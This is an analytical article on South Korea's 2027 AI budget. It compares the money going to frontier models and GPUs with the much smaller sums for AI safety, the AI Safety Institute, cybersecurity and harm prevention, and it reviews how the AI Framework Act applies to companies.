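Cho Yong-beom, the budget chief at the Ministry of Planning and Budget, called the next one or two years a "golden time" for becoming a top-three AI power. He was visiting FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips, before the government drafted its 2027 budget, Money Today reported. A few large companies such as Nvidia dominate the market for AI chips, but their GPUs are expensive and use a lot of power. Cho thinks this gives more efficient Korean chips a chance, and he promised that the state would help create the first market for them. The case for helping early is fairly good, because customers who build their systems around one company's chips are reluctant to switch.

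The history of the national foundation model project also supports the argument from urgency. The project, in which Korean companies compete for state support to build general-purpose AI models, began in 2025 with the aim of reaching about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Officials have since acknowledged that rapid progress abroad, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos, has changed the competition, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Korea fell further behind its target while spending heavily to reach it, and would presumably have fallen even further behind without the project.

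The same history makes it doubtful that one or two years will decide the race. If the leading models keep improving at this pace, Korea will have to spend just as urgently in 2029. Work on AI harms would then never be done if it had to wait until the race was over.

President Lee Jae-myung also makes an argument about growth. Korea's working-age population is shrinking and its productivity is stagnant. The Korea Times' *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (2026) reported that Lee wants to spend on industries that will enlarge the economy and so give the government more money to spend later. The draft budget for 2027 had 21.3 trillion won for three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), nearly twice as much as in 2026. In the budget the Assembly passed in December, AI gets almost a third of the Science Ministry's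 29.7 trillion won, up from a little over a fifth in 2026.

Lee's argument is about what to do first, and it works best for spending that can be delayed with little harm. Retraining workers might be such a case, if AI replaces their jobs only gradually. The argument works badly for studies that need a baseline from before most people used AI, and for helping fraud victims who are losing money now.

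### Dependence on American models

In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chair of the Strategy Committee, cited this example on 31 August at his first press conference in the post and warned that such controls could return at any time. He said Korea needs to be able to make frontier models itself because unequal access to the best models could leave some countries less capable than others (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

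Losing access to Mythos is particularly worrying because the model can find software weaknesses and plan break-ins at the level of a human expert. Without such a model, a country's defenders may not be able to find its weaknesses before attackers do. At a policy briefing on 16 July, after Washington had partly lifted the restriction, Lee compared Korea's position to having somebody else guard the gate of your house, when that guard may take offence, throw the gate open and leave. He told officials to prepare as if Korea had no access, according to OhmyNews' *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다"*.

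Bae admitted at the briefing that Korea's existing models were not good enough to respond to such a threat. He proposed to train one of them on security data and then build a Korean model as capable as Mythos. He said companies in the national project were receiving 753 advanced GPUs each and could reach that level with about 10,000. The government now plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate frontier AI programme that starts in March 2027.

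This is the government's best argument because it rests on something that has already happened. It also makes it harder to separate spending on capability from spending on harms, as critics do. If a Korean model finds a flaw in a hospital's software before criminals do, the money spent on that model has prevented an AI harm, even though a budget would list it as AI development.

But the protection covers only some harms. A Korean frontier model would do little for a teenager who depends too much on a chatbot, and criminals could misuse a Korean model as they do foreign ones. It is also uncertain whether the programme will deliver the promised independence. The Korea Times quotes two professors who see problems with running it alongside the older project. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects users to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would weaken the case for continuing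 both. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University recommends that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for the same data. Ha himself wants to review whether the older project is still viable.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are also a cheaper form of insurance for Korea. A foreign government can't easily take back a model that Korean companies have already downloaded. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so they would not fully replace Mythos for defending against skilled attackers.

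### Whether the arguments justify so little for harms

Urgency and dependence are good reasons to spend a great deal on capability, but they have little bearing on how much to spend on harms, because the sums are so different in size. The Science Ministry's draft budget for 2027 gave 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, 이데일리 reported. The government could have more than doubled that amount by moving 1% of the frontier programme's 4.7 trillion won, or 47 billion won, to safety and trust.

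Apart from money, the two goals could still compete for time and engineers. Strict rules might delay Korean products. Engineers who can test a frontier model can usually help build one, and the Science Ministry already struggles to hire AI specialists. These problems could justify caution about new regulation or large testing programmes. They hardly apply to a ten-year study by psychologists or a survey of workers, which would take few engineers away from building models and would not delay any product.

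The draft 2027 budget assumed revenue of 880.8 trillion won, about 60 trillion more than planned spending, thanks largely to a semiconductor boom. Even so, the finance authorities left out money that the Science Ministry had requested to run a new centre for managing software vulnerabilities at the Korea Internet & Security Agency, iNews24 reported in October. The request fits the government's own argument about cyberattacks. Bae told the parliamentary audit that officials had given the item lower priority because of the state of public finances, and that he would try to secure the money with the Assembly's help.

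At FuriosaAI, Cho promised to review all AI-related projects from scratch, cut those that were small or that ministries ran mainly out of habit, and concentrate money on projects that do more to build an AI industry. He did not mention projects on AI harms. But the Media Commission's reporting platform is small and does not build an industry, so an official who applied Cho's test strictly would have reason to cut it even if it worked.

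### Replies from the two ministries

The government also argues that it already deals with harms, though often without dedicated projects. A Science Ministry official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that more projects would count if safety and reliability were included, but did not say how many projects or how much money. The official was also talking about 2027, and so neither confirmed nor disputed the newspaper's count of two projects for 2026.

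The reply is partly fair, since safety tests do prevent some harms. It is a weaker answer to Hahn So-won's worries about learning and relationships, because a system can pass every security and reliability test and still make its users too dependent on it.

An Education Ministry official said the ministry had no separate new projects on AI's adverse effects in its 2027 proposal. To prevent problems such as overdependence, it was preparing guidelines on generative AI for elementary and middle schools and ethics principles for AI education, both for the second half of 2026. The official spoke only of new projects, so existing ones may include some relevant work. Guidelines are a reasonable first step because teachers need to know quickly what to allow. But finding out whether pupils who follow them learn better would take research, which needs funding.

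### An agreement, a forum and free AI

In March 2026 the Education Ministry, the Science Ministry and the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family signed a memorandum of understanding on a safe and inclusive AI society. They agreed to cooperate on protecting young people online, improve ethics and safety frameworks to prevent overdependence, and teach digital skills through schools and youth centres. The agreement matters because overdependence among teenagers is not clearly any one ministry's responsibility, so each could otherwise leave it to the others. But the newspaper's account mentions no money or deadlines, and six months later the Education Ministry had no new project as a result.

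The Science Ministry launched an AI Social Policy Forum on 27 April with the Korea Information Society Development Institute and NIA. Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University, chairs the forum. Its 42 members come from universities, industry, civic groups, the legal profession and other fields. Its three divisions cover technology and norms, shared growth and innovation, and society and trust. Their subjects include creators' rights over training data, transparency, and changes in the labour market, ZDNet Korea reported. The ministry intends to take the results to the Assembly, other ministries and the public before deciding on policies.

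The forum gives some of the critics' subjects a regular place in the ministry's work, but it collects opinions rather than new evidence. If nobody funds new studies of how AI affects workers or children, its 42 experts will have to rely on foreign research and their own experience.

The government also sees a lack of access to AI as a social harm. Bae told the audit in October that every citizen would have free, unlimited use of a service called "AI for Everyone" by the end of the year (이, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "연말 '모두의 AI' 출시…AI 3대 강국 입지 다질 것"*). It will include agents that tell people about public services they need and apply on their behalf. Bae also promised AI education for the whole population, to keep differences in skill from turning into economic and social gaps. In July the ministry had set a target of offering such education to 5.14 million people in 2026.

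Jeong Jong-oh, the iNews24 columnist who criticised the ministry, lists the same gap among the problems it neglects, so the service addresses part of his complaint. But it may worsen the problem Hahn raised, because a free assistant without usage limits will probably increase the number of people who rely on AI every day. That is a good reason to study overdependence before and after the launch.

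### Harms in the AI Action Plan

The best evidence that the government has thought about harms is its AI Action Plan of February 2026, a three-year plan in which the Strategy Committee divided its work into 99 tasks. At least twelve of the tasks, about one in eight, concern safety, trust or the social effects of AI. That is a far larger share than the newspaper found among budget projects. One of the twelve, task 99, covers international AI safety governance. The table lists the other eleven, with the lead body for each and an example of the work required.

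| Task | Lead body | Example of what it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Security industry | Science Ministry | Give emergency help to small companies hit by AI attacks | End of 2026 |
| 10. Cybersecurity | Science Ministry | Plan safeguards against errors and misuse of AI agents | End of 2026 |
| 11. National security | National Intelligence Service | Set up regular attack tests for AI in the public sector | Mid-2027 |
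| 83. Ethics | Science Ministry | Study AI's effects on society | Every year from 2026 |
| 84. Public debate | Science Ministry | Run at least five policy projects with civic groups | End of 2026 |
| 87. Lifetime finances | Ministry of Finance and Economy | Research AI's effects on work, income and assets | End of 2026 |
| 88. Jobs | Labour Ministry | Set up compensation for income lost to technological change | Mid-2027 |
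| 89. Welfare and care | Welfare Ministry | Build a system to prevent emotional and psychological side effects | End of 2027 |
| 91. AI crime | Media Commission | Create a network that blocks AI crime in real time | End of 2026 |
| 92. Financial safety | Financial Services Commission | Draw up a roadmap that includes better fraud detection | March 2026 |
| 96. AI in education | Education Ministry | Design a system for testing AI services before schools adopt them | End of 2026 |

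The list covers much of what the critics want. Task 89 addresses the emotional effects that Hahn says researchers neglect, and task 88 includes rights for workers to get information about the algorithms that affect them. A recommendation under another task, on training AI specialists at universities, gave the Education Ministry until March 2026 to plan support for research in the humanities, social sciences and arts on how people and AI can live together. If the ministry has done so, the complaint that such research cannot get funding is at least partly out of date. But the recommendation does not mention risks or long-term studies, so the money could go to quite different work.

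None of the eleven tasks in the table has a budget in won. Task 10 comes closest, requiring the Science Ministry to raise investment in next-generation security technology to about 3% of all research and development spending by the end of 2030. If that refers to the government's whole research budget, which is 39.4 trillion won in 2027, 3% would be nearly 1.2 trillion won a year. That would be a very large increase, but it would pay for encryption and defences against hacking, and the target is four years away.

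The lack of sums does not by itself show neglect, because the plan is separate from the yearly budget and its task on buying more than 50,000 GPUs has no price either. But the committee chose to include figures in other tasks. In the title of task 45, it promises a growth fund of more than 150 trillion won to help create large AI companies, and in another task it suggests reserving perhaps 10% to 20% of spending on AI in public services for data and AI in the public interest. It suggests no similar share for work on harms.

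Ministries therefore have to find the money each year, and the results so far are mixed. The Media Commission leads the task on AI crime. The committee's goal for that task is close to "zero AI crime" and full recovery of victims' losses. The commission is to build the blocking network with telecommunications companies, banks and online platforms, and to help run a service that gives victims psychological and legal support. The two commission projects in the newspaper's count have a total of 1.4 billion won, which cannot pay for all that. The police and other ministries share the task and may pay for much of it from budgets that do not count as AI spending. The commission must also teach people about AI's adverse effects, but the draft budget for 2027 cut its funding for internet ethics education.

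The yearly study of AI's effects on society appears to be the survey that NIA is now running, without workers and with less money for 2027. The Science Ministry produced the new ethics principles that task 83 required, but they appeared in August, after the end-of-June deadline.

In May 2026 the government considered 88% of the plan's 326 recommendations to be on track, according to Digital Today. This is limited evidence that people have benefited, because many of the early deadlines only require a ministry to write a plan or a guideline.

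### The safety measures promised for December

The Science Ministry may already have been required to take some of the safety measures it promised at the October audit. The Action Plan gives the ministry until the end of the year to produce safeguards for AI agents and an improved checklist that companies can use to review the ethics of their own systems.

The Assembly has already passed the budget, which limits what the measures can do in 2027. The ministry would have to pay for any new measures from money already in the budget, unless the government found reserves or passed a supplementary budget. New rules, or a decision to move money from GPUs to safety testing, would be easier to arrange than a new research programme.

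## How much money goes to AI harms under wider definitions

A Science Ministry official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that more projects would qualify if safety and reliability counted, but gave no amounts. Figures from the ministry and legislators provide some of those amounts. The starting point is 1.418 billion won in 2026 for the Media Commission's two dedicated projects, or 4.118 billion with the Science Ministry's deepfake trial. Each wider definition includes more money, but also more spending that has little to do with AI harms.

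### The AI Safety Institute

Korea's AI Safety Institute is probably the clearest example of safety work that the newspaper's test excludes. It opened in November 2024 as an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won (about $6.7 million), according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. That is six times what the two dedicated projects get, and 0.17% of the Science Ministry's AI budget. The budget figure comes from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party legislator.

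The institute's evaluation office has seven people, six who test models and one who works on law and norms. The testers check whether a model would help with a cyberattack or give out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get around the developer's safeguards. They have five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little to test the largest models properly.

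Kim Myung-joo, who heads the institute, told ZDNet Korea that it had assessed the models in the national foundation model project. He said it had helped check AI systems at the internet company Kakao and at the National Assembly before they went into use, and had studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research institute. Foreign test results can't fully replace this work, because the same model may get different safety results in Korean than in English.

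Some of the institute's work closely resembles the smaller of the two dedicated projects, the Media Commission's reporting platform, so a definition that counts the platform but not the institute is hard to defend. In November 2026 the Science Ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 people who report AI errors and risks. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies concerned. It also plans to open a portal where anyone can report a risk and get information or a referral to the right agency, in early 2027 at the earliest.

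Some of the money spent on testing does not prevent harm. The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and Kim said companies do not open their models to testers just because the institute wants to test them.

### What the 27.4 billion won includes

The broadest official category of safety spending is the Science Ministry's budget for AI safety and trust. Lee Ju-hee presented the draft figure for 2027, 27.4 billion won (about $20 million), at the October audit. That is 0.3% of the ministry's AI budget. 박 reported that the category covers safety evaluation and verification, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), responses to deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social impact.

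About 65.2% of the ministry's AI money, or 6.149 trillion won, goes to performance and infrastructure, which covers model development, computing and data. That is about 224 times the 27.4 billion won for addressing AI harms. About 3.25 trillion won falls into neither category.

In the draft, funding for safety and trust grows by 36% and funding for performance and infrastructure by 116%. The same data therefore imply that in 2026 the ministry had about 20 billion won for safety and trust and 2.85 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, or roughly 141 times as much. The ratio was 36 to one in 2024, and in 2023 the ministry classed none of its money as safety and trust.

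*과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026) breaks down the ministry's draft item by item. Research on AI safety technology rises from 7.9 billion won to 15.2 billion. If that research belongs to the safety and trust category, as its name suggests, it makes up more than half of the category's 27.4 billion won and accounts for the entire increase of about 7.3 billion. The rest of the category would then stay at about 12.2 billion won in both years.

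The institute's 2026 budget, the deepfake trial and the survey of AI's social impact together come to about 12.1 billion won, so the rest of the category may contain little else. This could be a coincidence, and the sum counts some money twice if the institute also does some of the safety research. But if the estimate is about right, testing, ethics and work on deepfakes get almost no additional money in a year when the ministry's AI budget grows by 85%.

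The draft raises the ministry's AI budget by 4.33 trillion won. About one won in every 600 of that increase goes to safety and trust, a smaller share than they have of the existing budget.

The category also excludes the Media Commission's projects, because it covers only the Science Ministry, and it leaves out some of that ministry's own work on harms. The ministry placed some research on deepfake crime under a heading for "balanced growth", alongside research on disasters and illegal drugs, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That heading has 853.7 billion won and is separate from the ministry's AI budget, so a search of the AI budget would miss the research.

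### Defences against AI-driven attacks

The largest omission is cybersecurity. 장 lists three new AI security projects in the ministry's 2027 draft:

- 50 billion won to build a base for training cybersecurity AI
- 55 billion won to develop a defence technology called "AI Cyber Shield Dome"
- 70 billion won for services that help small companies respond to AI threats

Each of the three costs more than the whole safety and trust figure of 27.4 billion won, so none can be part of it. They belong to the same ministry, year and draft as that figure, so it is reasonable to add them. Doing so brings the total to 202.4 billion won, about 2.1% of the ministry's AI budget, and lowers the ratio from 224 to one to about 30 to one.

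Counting these projects changes the result more than any other step. The 70 billion won project has a good case for inclusion, since its stated purpose is to deal with threats from AI. It might even pass the newspaper's test for a dedicated project in a repeat of the count for 2027. The case for the training project is less clear, because it builds AI capability as well as a defence.

Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) also puts the cost of a Korean AI security model at 70 billion won. This may be the services project under another description, so adding it could count the same money twice.

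The best available figures for 2026 are much broader. 강 reported that the Science Ministry has 79.1 billion won for preventing and responding to hacking, slightly less than the 79.5 billion it had in 2025. Its whole information security budget is 366.3 billion won. Both 2026 budgets also cover attacks that don't involve AI, so they are upper limits on what the ministry spends against AI-driven hacking. Once most attackers use AI, nearly all of this spending will address an AI harm, even if the ministry's work doesn't change.

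The ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency already use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and software. The government has identified about 1,200 companies, in fields such as finance, health care and energy, where a hack would do especially wide damage, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼*. The draft budget had 175 billion won for new security projects but left out the agency's vulnerability centre, so new technology seems to have been easier to fund than routine checks.

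### AI used against older crimes

The widest definition includes projects that use AI against harms that AI may not have caused. Several of the Science Ministry's ten AI services for everyday life fit this definition. The voice phishing service will collect data on phishing calls and share it with private companies so they can better detect and block such calls. Besides looking for exploitation material, the child protection service will scan social media for signs of depression, running away or violence and put young people in touch with counsellors. Shin & Kim describe the services but give no budgets, so there is no figure for this definition.

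Even if the amount spent on these services were known, it would be doubtful to count it as spending on AI harms. They are AI projects because they use AI, whatever problem they address. One of the ten helps the coast guard find smugglers and illegal fishing boats in aerial footage. It counts if the definition includes any use of AI to protect the public. A counselling centre for deepfake victims that doesn't use AI might never appear in the AI budget, although it would deal directly with an AI harm.

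A better test is whether a project would still be needed if criminals had no AI. Detecting illegal fishing boats would still be needed, as would most of the work against child exploitation material. The voice phishing project is harder to classify, because how much of it should count depends on how many of the calls involve AI.

Such tools can also cause AI harms. A system that scans teenagers' posts may mistake a joke for a crisis or miss a real crisis, and it handles very sensitive data. So it would be odd to count its whole budget as spending to reduce AI harms.

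The table leaves this last group out. Its rows overlap and come from different years, so they do not add up to a total.

| What counts | Body and year | Billion won |
|---|---|---|
| The two dedicated projects | Media Commission, 2026 | 1.4 |
| The deepfake trial | Science Ministry, 2026 | 2.7 |
| Testing and research at the institute | AI Safety Institute, 2026 | 8.9 |
| AI safety and trust | Science Ministry, 2026 | about 20 |
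| AI safety and trust | Science Ministry, 2027 draft | 27.4 |
| AI safety and trust, plus three new security projects | Science Ministry, 2027 draft | 202.4 |
| Response to hacking of all kinds | Science Ministry, 2026 | 79.1 |
| All information security | Science Ministry, 2026 | 366.3 |

The official was therefore right that the newspaper's test misses a good deal of spending. The Science Ministry's safety and trust budget for 2026 is by itself about 14 times the budget of the two dedicated projects. But it is still only about 0.4% of the ministry's AI budget, and the share rises above 1% only if cybersecurity is included.

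### AI in the 2027 budget

The cabinet approved the draft budget for 2027 on 1 September 2026. It allocates 9.4211 trillion won to the Science Ministry for AI, 57% of the government's AI total, which implies about 16.5 trillion won for all ministries. That is two thirds more than the 9.9 trillion won in 2026. In Lee Ju-hee's data, the ministry's AI budget is 9.4308 trillion won, which is 9.7 billion won (0.1%) higher. That difference is more than a third of the safety and trust budget.

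The ministry divided its AI money into four headings:

| Heading | 2026 (trillion won) | 2027 draft (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level AI models and technology | 2.6146 | 5.5937 |
| AI services and their use | 1.2067 | 1.8611 |
| "AI inclusive society", including talent and education | 0.9744 | 1.1707 |
| Three megaprojects | 0.2981 | 0.7956 |
| Total | 5.0938 | 9.4211 |

The four headings account for the whole total in both years, so safety has no heading of its own. Safety research comes under models and technology, along with work on smaller models and autonomous agents. No combination of the headings adds up to the 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, so whoever calculated that figure must have sorted the ministry's projects into different categories. Some of those choices were probably matters of judgement.

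Accounts of the 2027 draft also include a larger figure, 21.3 trillion won, which covers AI and the three government-wide megaprojects. Much of it pays for things few people would call AI. Financial News lists 1.5 trillion won for a semiconductor cluster in the southwest, 610.8 billion to stabilise the power grid, 500 billion in new capital for the state electricity company and 250 billion for the state water company. The 12 trillion won in the article's headline does not match these or the other sums in the article.

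The megaprojects also appear in several ministries' budgets in different amounts. The Science Ministry has about 0.8 trillion won for its part. The industry ministry has 3.7 trillion for its part and for AI in manufacturing, more than twice as much as in 2026, according to 세계일보's *AI·성장동력 집중… ‘3대 메가’에 119%↑ 3.7조 [내년도 예산안 처리]*. The 27.4 billion won is 0.13% of 21.3 trillion, but the comparison is unfair because it sets one ministry's safety spending against the whole government's spending on power lines, water pipes and chip factories.

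The other ministries' AI projects may include safety work that nobody counts separately. The transport ministry's budget for autonomous driving, for example, rises from 61.8 billion won in 2026 to 832.5 billion in 2027. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is an AI harm, and a programme of that size presumably includes some safety testing. If 5% of the 2027 budget goes to testing, that is about 42 billion won, more than the Science Ministry's entire safety and trust budget. Uncounted work of this kind is the main reason to treat every figure for safety spending as incomplete.

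### What the Assembly passed on 2 December

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The Assembly added 10.3 trillion won and cut 6.2 trillion, raising total spending from 820.9 trillion in the draft to 825 trillion.

The Science Ministry's final budget was 29.729 trillion won, 81.5 billion more than in the draft, and its AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion. It is unclear whether the money for safety and trust changed. The ministry published only about two pages on its final budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, and the amounts for AI in that account are rounded to the nearest 100 billion won or so. The Assembly could therefore have doubled or abolished the safety budget without changing the published AI total.

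The lists of changes show no sign of an increase. 세계일보's *국회심의서 '4.1조원' 역대 최대 순증…국가채무비율 0.3%p 개선* describes the main additions, two of which involve AI. The Assembly added 18.1 billion won to help film and video makers pay for AI subscriptions, and 15 billion won for swarms of AI drones to counter North Korean drones. Neither is a safety project in the relevant sense. The subscription money is twice the AI Safety Institute's 2026 budget, so the Assembly could find sums of the size that safety work would need.

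The lists may have left out smaller changes, which would be hard to check from the public record. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that items the committees had put on hold went to small meetings that kept no minutes.

Safety was not a prominent complaint from industry and universities afterwards. Most of the people interviewed in 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, wanted the government to buy Korean AI products, support smaller companies or fund basic research. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, mentioned liability for AI errors, privacy and the transparency of algorithms, but as problems companies will face when they adopt AI.

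### What GPUs do to the ratio

The 224-to-one ratio compares very different kinds of purchase. The Science Ministry plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, or 385 million won (about $290,000) each. At that price, the whole safety and trust budget would buy 71 GPUs, which would add less than 1% to the ministry's order. The same money could employ 274 researchers for a year if each cost 100 million won, and a team of that size would greatly expand safety testing in Korea.

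So the ratio is a poor measure of how much work gets done on each side. One way to correct for this is to exclude the most expensive purchases, as the table does, on the assumption that the ministry's GPU and training-data projects both belong to performance and infrastructure. The 2026 figures are estimates calculated from the growth rates.

| Spending compared with safety and trust | 2026 | 2027 draft |
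|---|---|---|
| All performance and infrastructure | 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 |
| Without the GPU project | 38 to 1 | 84 to 1 |
| Without the GPU and training-data projects | 36 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

GPUs account for well over half of the 2027 ratio, which supports the government's side. But the ratio also grows without them, mostly because the ministry's data project rises from 30 billion won to 800 billion. Without the GPUs or the data project, the ratio still rises by about half, so Lee Ju-hee's basic point holds even though her number is exaggerated.

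Safety work also needs money for more than salaries. Kim Myung-joo said that testing AI agents takes more computing power and money than testing chatbots. Testers used to be able to ask a model a fixed list of questions and grade the answers. To find out whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, they have to let it search for a weakness, enter a simulated system and work towards a goal, and repeat this many times. The institute has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies would share.

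The Science Ministry could meet much of this need without a larger safety budget. If it set aside 100 of its 10,000 new GPUs for testing, it would be lending the institute equipment worth 38.5 billion won, more than the 27.4 billion won it plans to spend on safety and trust. The official ratio would not change. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly has priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources, according to 김. Judging whether Korea takes safety testing seriously probably requires looking at access to GPUs as well as money.

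### What other governments spend

Comparing safety institutes avoids some of these problems because they do broadly similar work. The figures below come mainly from Lee Jeong-heon's office and are converted into won. The last column shows each budget divided by the country's approximate population.

| Country | Budget (billion won) | Staff | Won per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8.9 | 6 technical evaluators | about 170 |
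| United Kingdom | about 121.6 | about 200, over 100 of them technical | about 1,800 |
| Japan | more than 80 | 31, rising to 60 in 2026 | about 650 |
| United States | about 23.2 | 34, with plans for 80 | about 70 |

Britain's budget is nearly 14 times Korea's, and Kim Myung-joo considers Britain the leader in testing methods. Japan has about nine times Korea's budget and eventually wants a staff of around 200. The United States has a larger institute than Korea but spends less per resident.

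These comparisons are rough. Korea's staff figure includes only the people who test models, while Britain's includes everyone at the institute. Japan's amount includes a supplementary budget and may cover related work outside its institute. Britain's institute focuses on national security and public safety, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and AI that acts on its own. Its budget therefore doesn't show what Britain spends on deepfake victims or on children who rely on chatbots.

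The American figure is particularly uncertain. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts the US agency's budget at $10 million a year, or about 13 billion won, which is little more than half of what Lee's office reports. For Britain, Mint gives an annual budget of about £66 million, which matches the figure from Lee's office. It also mentions £240 million that the institute received from the government in 2025. That is more than three times the annual budget, so it is presumably meant to last for several years.

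To match Britain's spending per resident, Korea would need to give its institute about 90 billion won a year, ten times its present budget. That amount would be about 0.5% of the government's AI budget for 2027.

### Proposals for a fixed share

Some researchers want governments to set aside a fixed share of AI research money for safety. In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

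Korea is nowhere near that. The government has 4.0 trillion won for AI research and development in 2027 (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*). This is a better basis for comparison than the whole AI budget because it probably excludes the 3.85 trillion won for GPUs, which would leave little for other research. A third of it would be about 1.3 trillion won, nearly 50 times the 27.4 billion won that the Science Ministry's draft gave to safety and trust. That 27.4 billion won equals 0.7% of the research money, and the safety technology research alone equals 0.4%. Other ministries may fund safety research too, but they would have to spend far more than the Science Ministry does to close the gap.

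Under the proposal, safety would get a fixed share of Korea's AI budget, so its funding would grow with that budget and safety projects would no longer have to compete each year with projects meant to create new industries. But the rule would be easy to evade. The Science Ministry could raise its share from 0.7% to about 5% without spending more, by reclassifying its three new security projects as safety. To prevent this, the rule would need a strict definition of safety research and somebody outside the ministries to apply it.

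Korea also lacks the people to spend so much money well. An institute with six technical evaluators cannot make good use of hundreds of billions of won in a year or two. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the government pays to train specialists in AI, semiconductors and security but has no proper programme for specialists in AI reliability. Park's company offers such training and would benefit from a programme, but the institute's small number of evaluators is consistent with his complaint. Kim Myung-joo also wants to develop specialist companies, because testing whether AI helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it makes teenagers dependent.

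A third of research spending is therefore not a realistic target for 2027 or 2028. It seems more practical to raise the institute's budget to the British level per resident over several years and guarantee it a share of the new GPUs. The long-term studies that Hahn So-won wants would still need separate funding.

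## Whether law, guidance and coordination can replace dedicated projects

A law can protect people from AI harms at little cost to the state, because the companies that must obey it pay for most of the safeguards. South Korea has about 2,500 AI companies, and the AI Framework Act applies to about 1,800 of them, according to a Science Ministry survey reported by SBS. If each of these 1,800 spent 10 million won a year on safeguards, the total would be 18 billion won, nearly thirteen times what the Media Commission's two dedicated projects receive. So the projects' small budget need not mean poor protection, provided the Act makes companies do things they would otherwise skip.

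Even a strict law could replace only some projects. It works best against harms that a known company causes and can prevent, such as a biased hiring tool. Criminals who clone voices will not label them as AI-generated, so fighting fraud also takes police work and detection tools. Rules for companies will not produce a ten-year study of how chatbots affect children either, unless they require the companies to fund one.

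### What companies have to do

Article 1 of the Act lists protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness among its purposes (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025)). According to ZDNet Korea, Kim Kyung-man, who headed the Science Ministry's AI policy office when the Act took effect, said more than 80% of its articles promote the AI industry.

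That is an exaggeration. The Act now has 46 articles. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list, 17 of them are in the chapter on technology and industry and ten are in the chapter on ethics and trust. Even if every article outside the ethics chapter counted as promotion, including the definitions and penalties, the share would be only 78%. But Kim was right that duties make up a small part of the Act. Nearly all of the duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

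Transparency is the duty that affects most companies. A company that offers generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance and mark what generative AI produces. The mark must be noticeable on deepfakes that are hard to tell from the real thing. Other material that leaves the service can instead carry an invisible mark in the file's data. Foreign companies such as Google and OpenAI have the same duty, but private users do not.

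The Act's safety duty covers only very large models, trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. According to a summary of the Act by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety accidents and report the results to the science minister. In January 2026 the science ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad met all the duty's criteria. That may have changed, since developers keep training larger models.

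The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, defined as AI that poses a serious risk to people in one of ten fields: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, judgements about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of pupils. The government can add fields by decree.

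### How the rules apply to a hiring tool

Suppose a car parts maker receives 1,000 job applications and buys software that scores and ranks them. Its staff read only the top 100.

Under Article 33, a company must check whether an AI product is high-impact before offering it. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer, explains how in an iNews24 column, *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). The company first compares the product with the Act's ten fields. The field depends on how people use the AI, so software that ranks job applicants falls under hiring even at a car-parts maker. Lee thinks the field that includes hiring may also cover promotions, staff appraisals and insurance decisions, because the Act gives hiring and lending only as examples.

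The company then has to judge how much the tool influences the outcome. Under the ministry's guideline, it considers how far the risk extends, how serious and frequent the damage could be, and how much a person really takes part in the decision. A tool that corrects spelling in CVs would not be high-impact, but one that ranks applicants probably would be, because the ranking effectively determines who is rejected.

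The ministry described the category much more narrowly in January. Kim Kyung-man said that AI is high-impact only if it works without any human involvement, and that hiring and lending tools are exempt if a person makes the final decision. The ministry could name only one current example, self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver ready to take over. Lee takes a stricter view, writing that a manager's name on the approval form is unlikely to make a tool exempt if staff simply copy its ranking.

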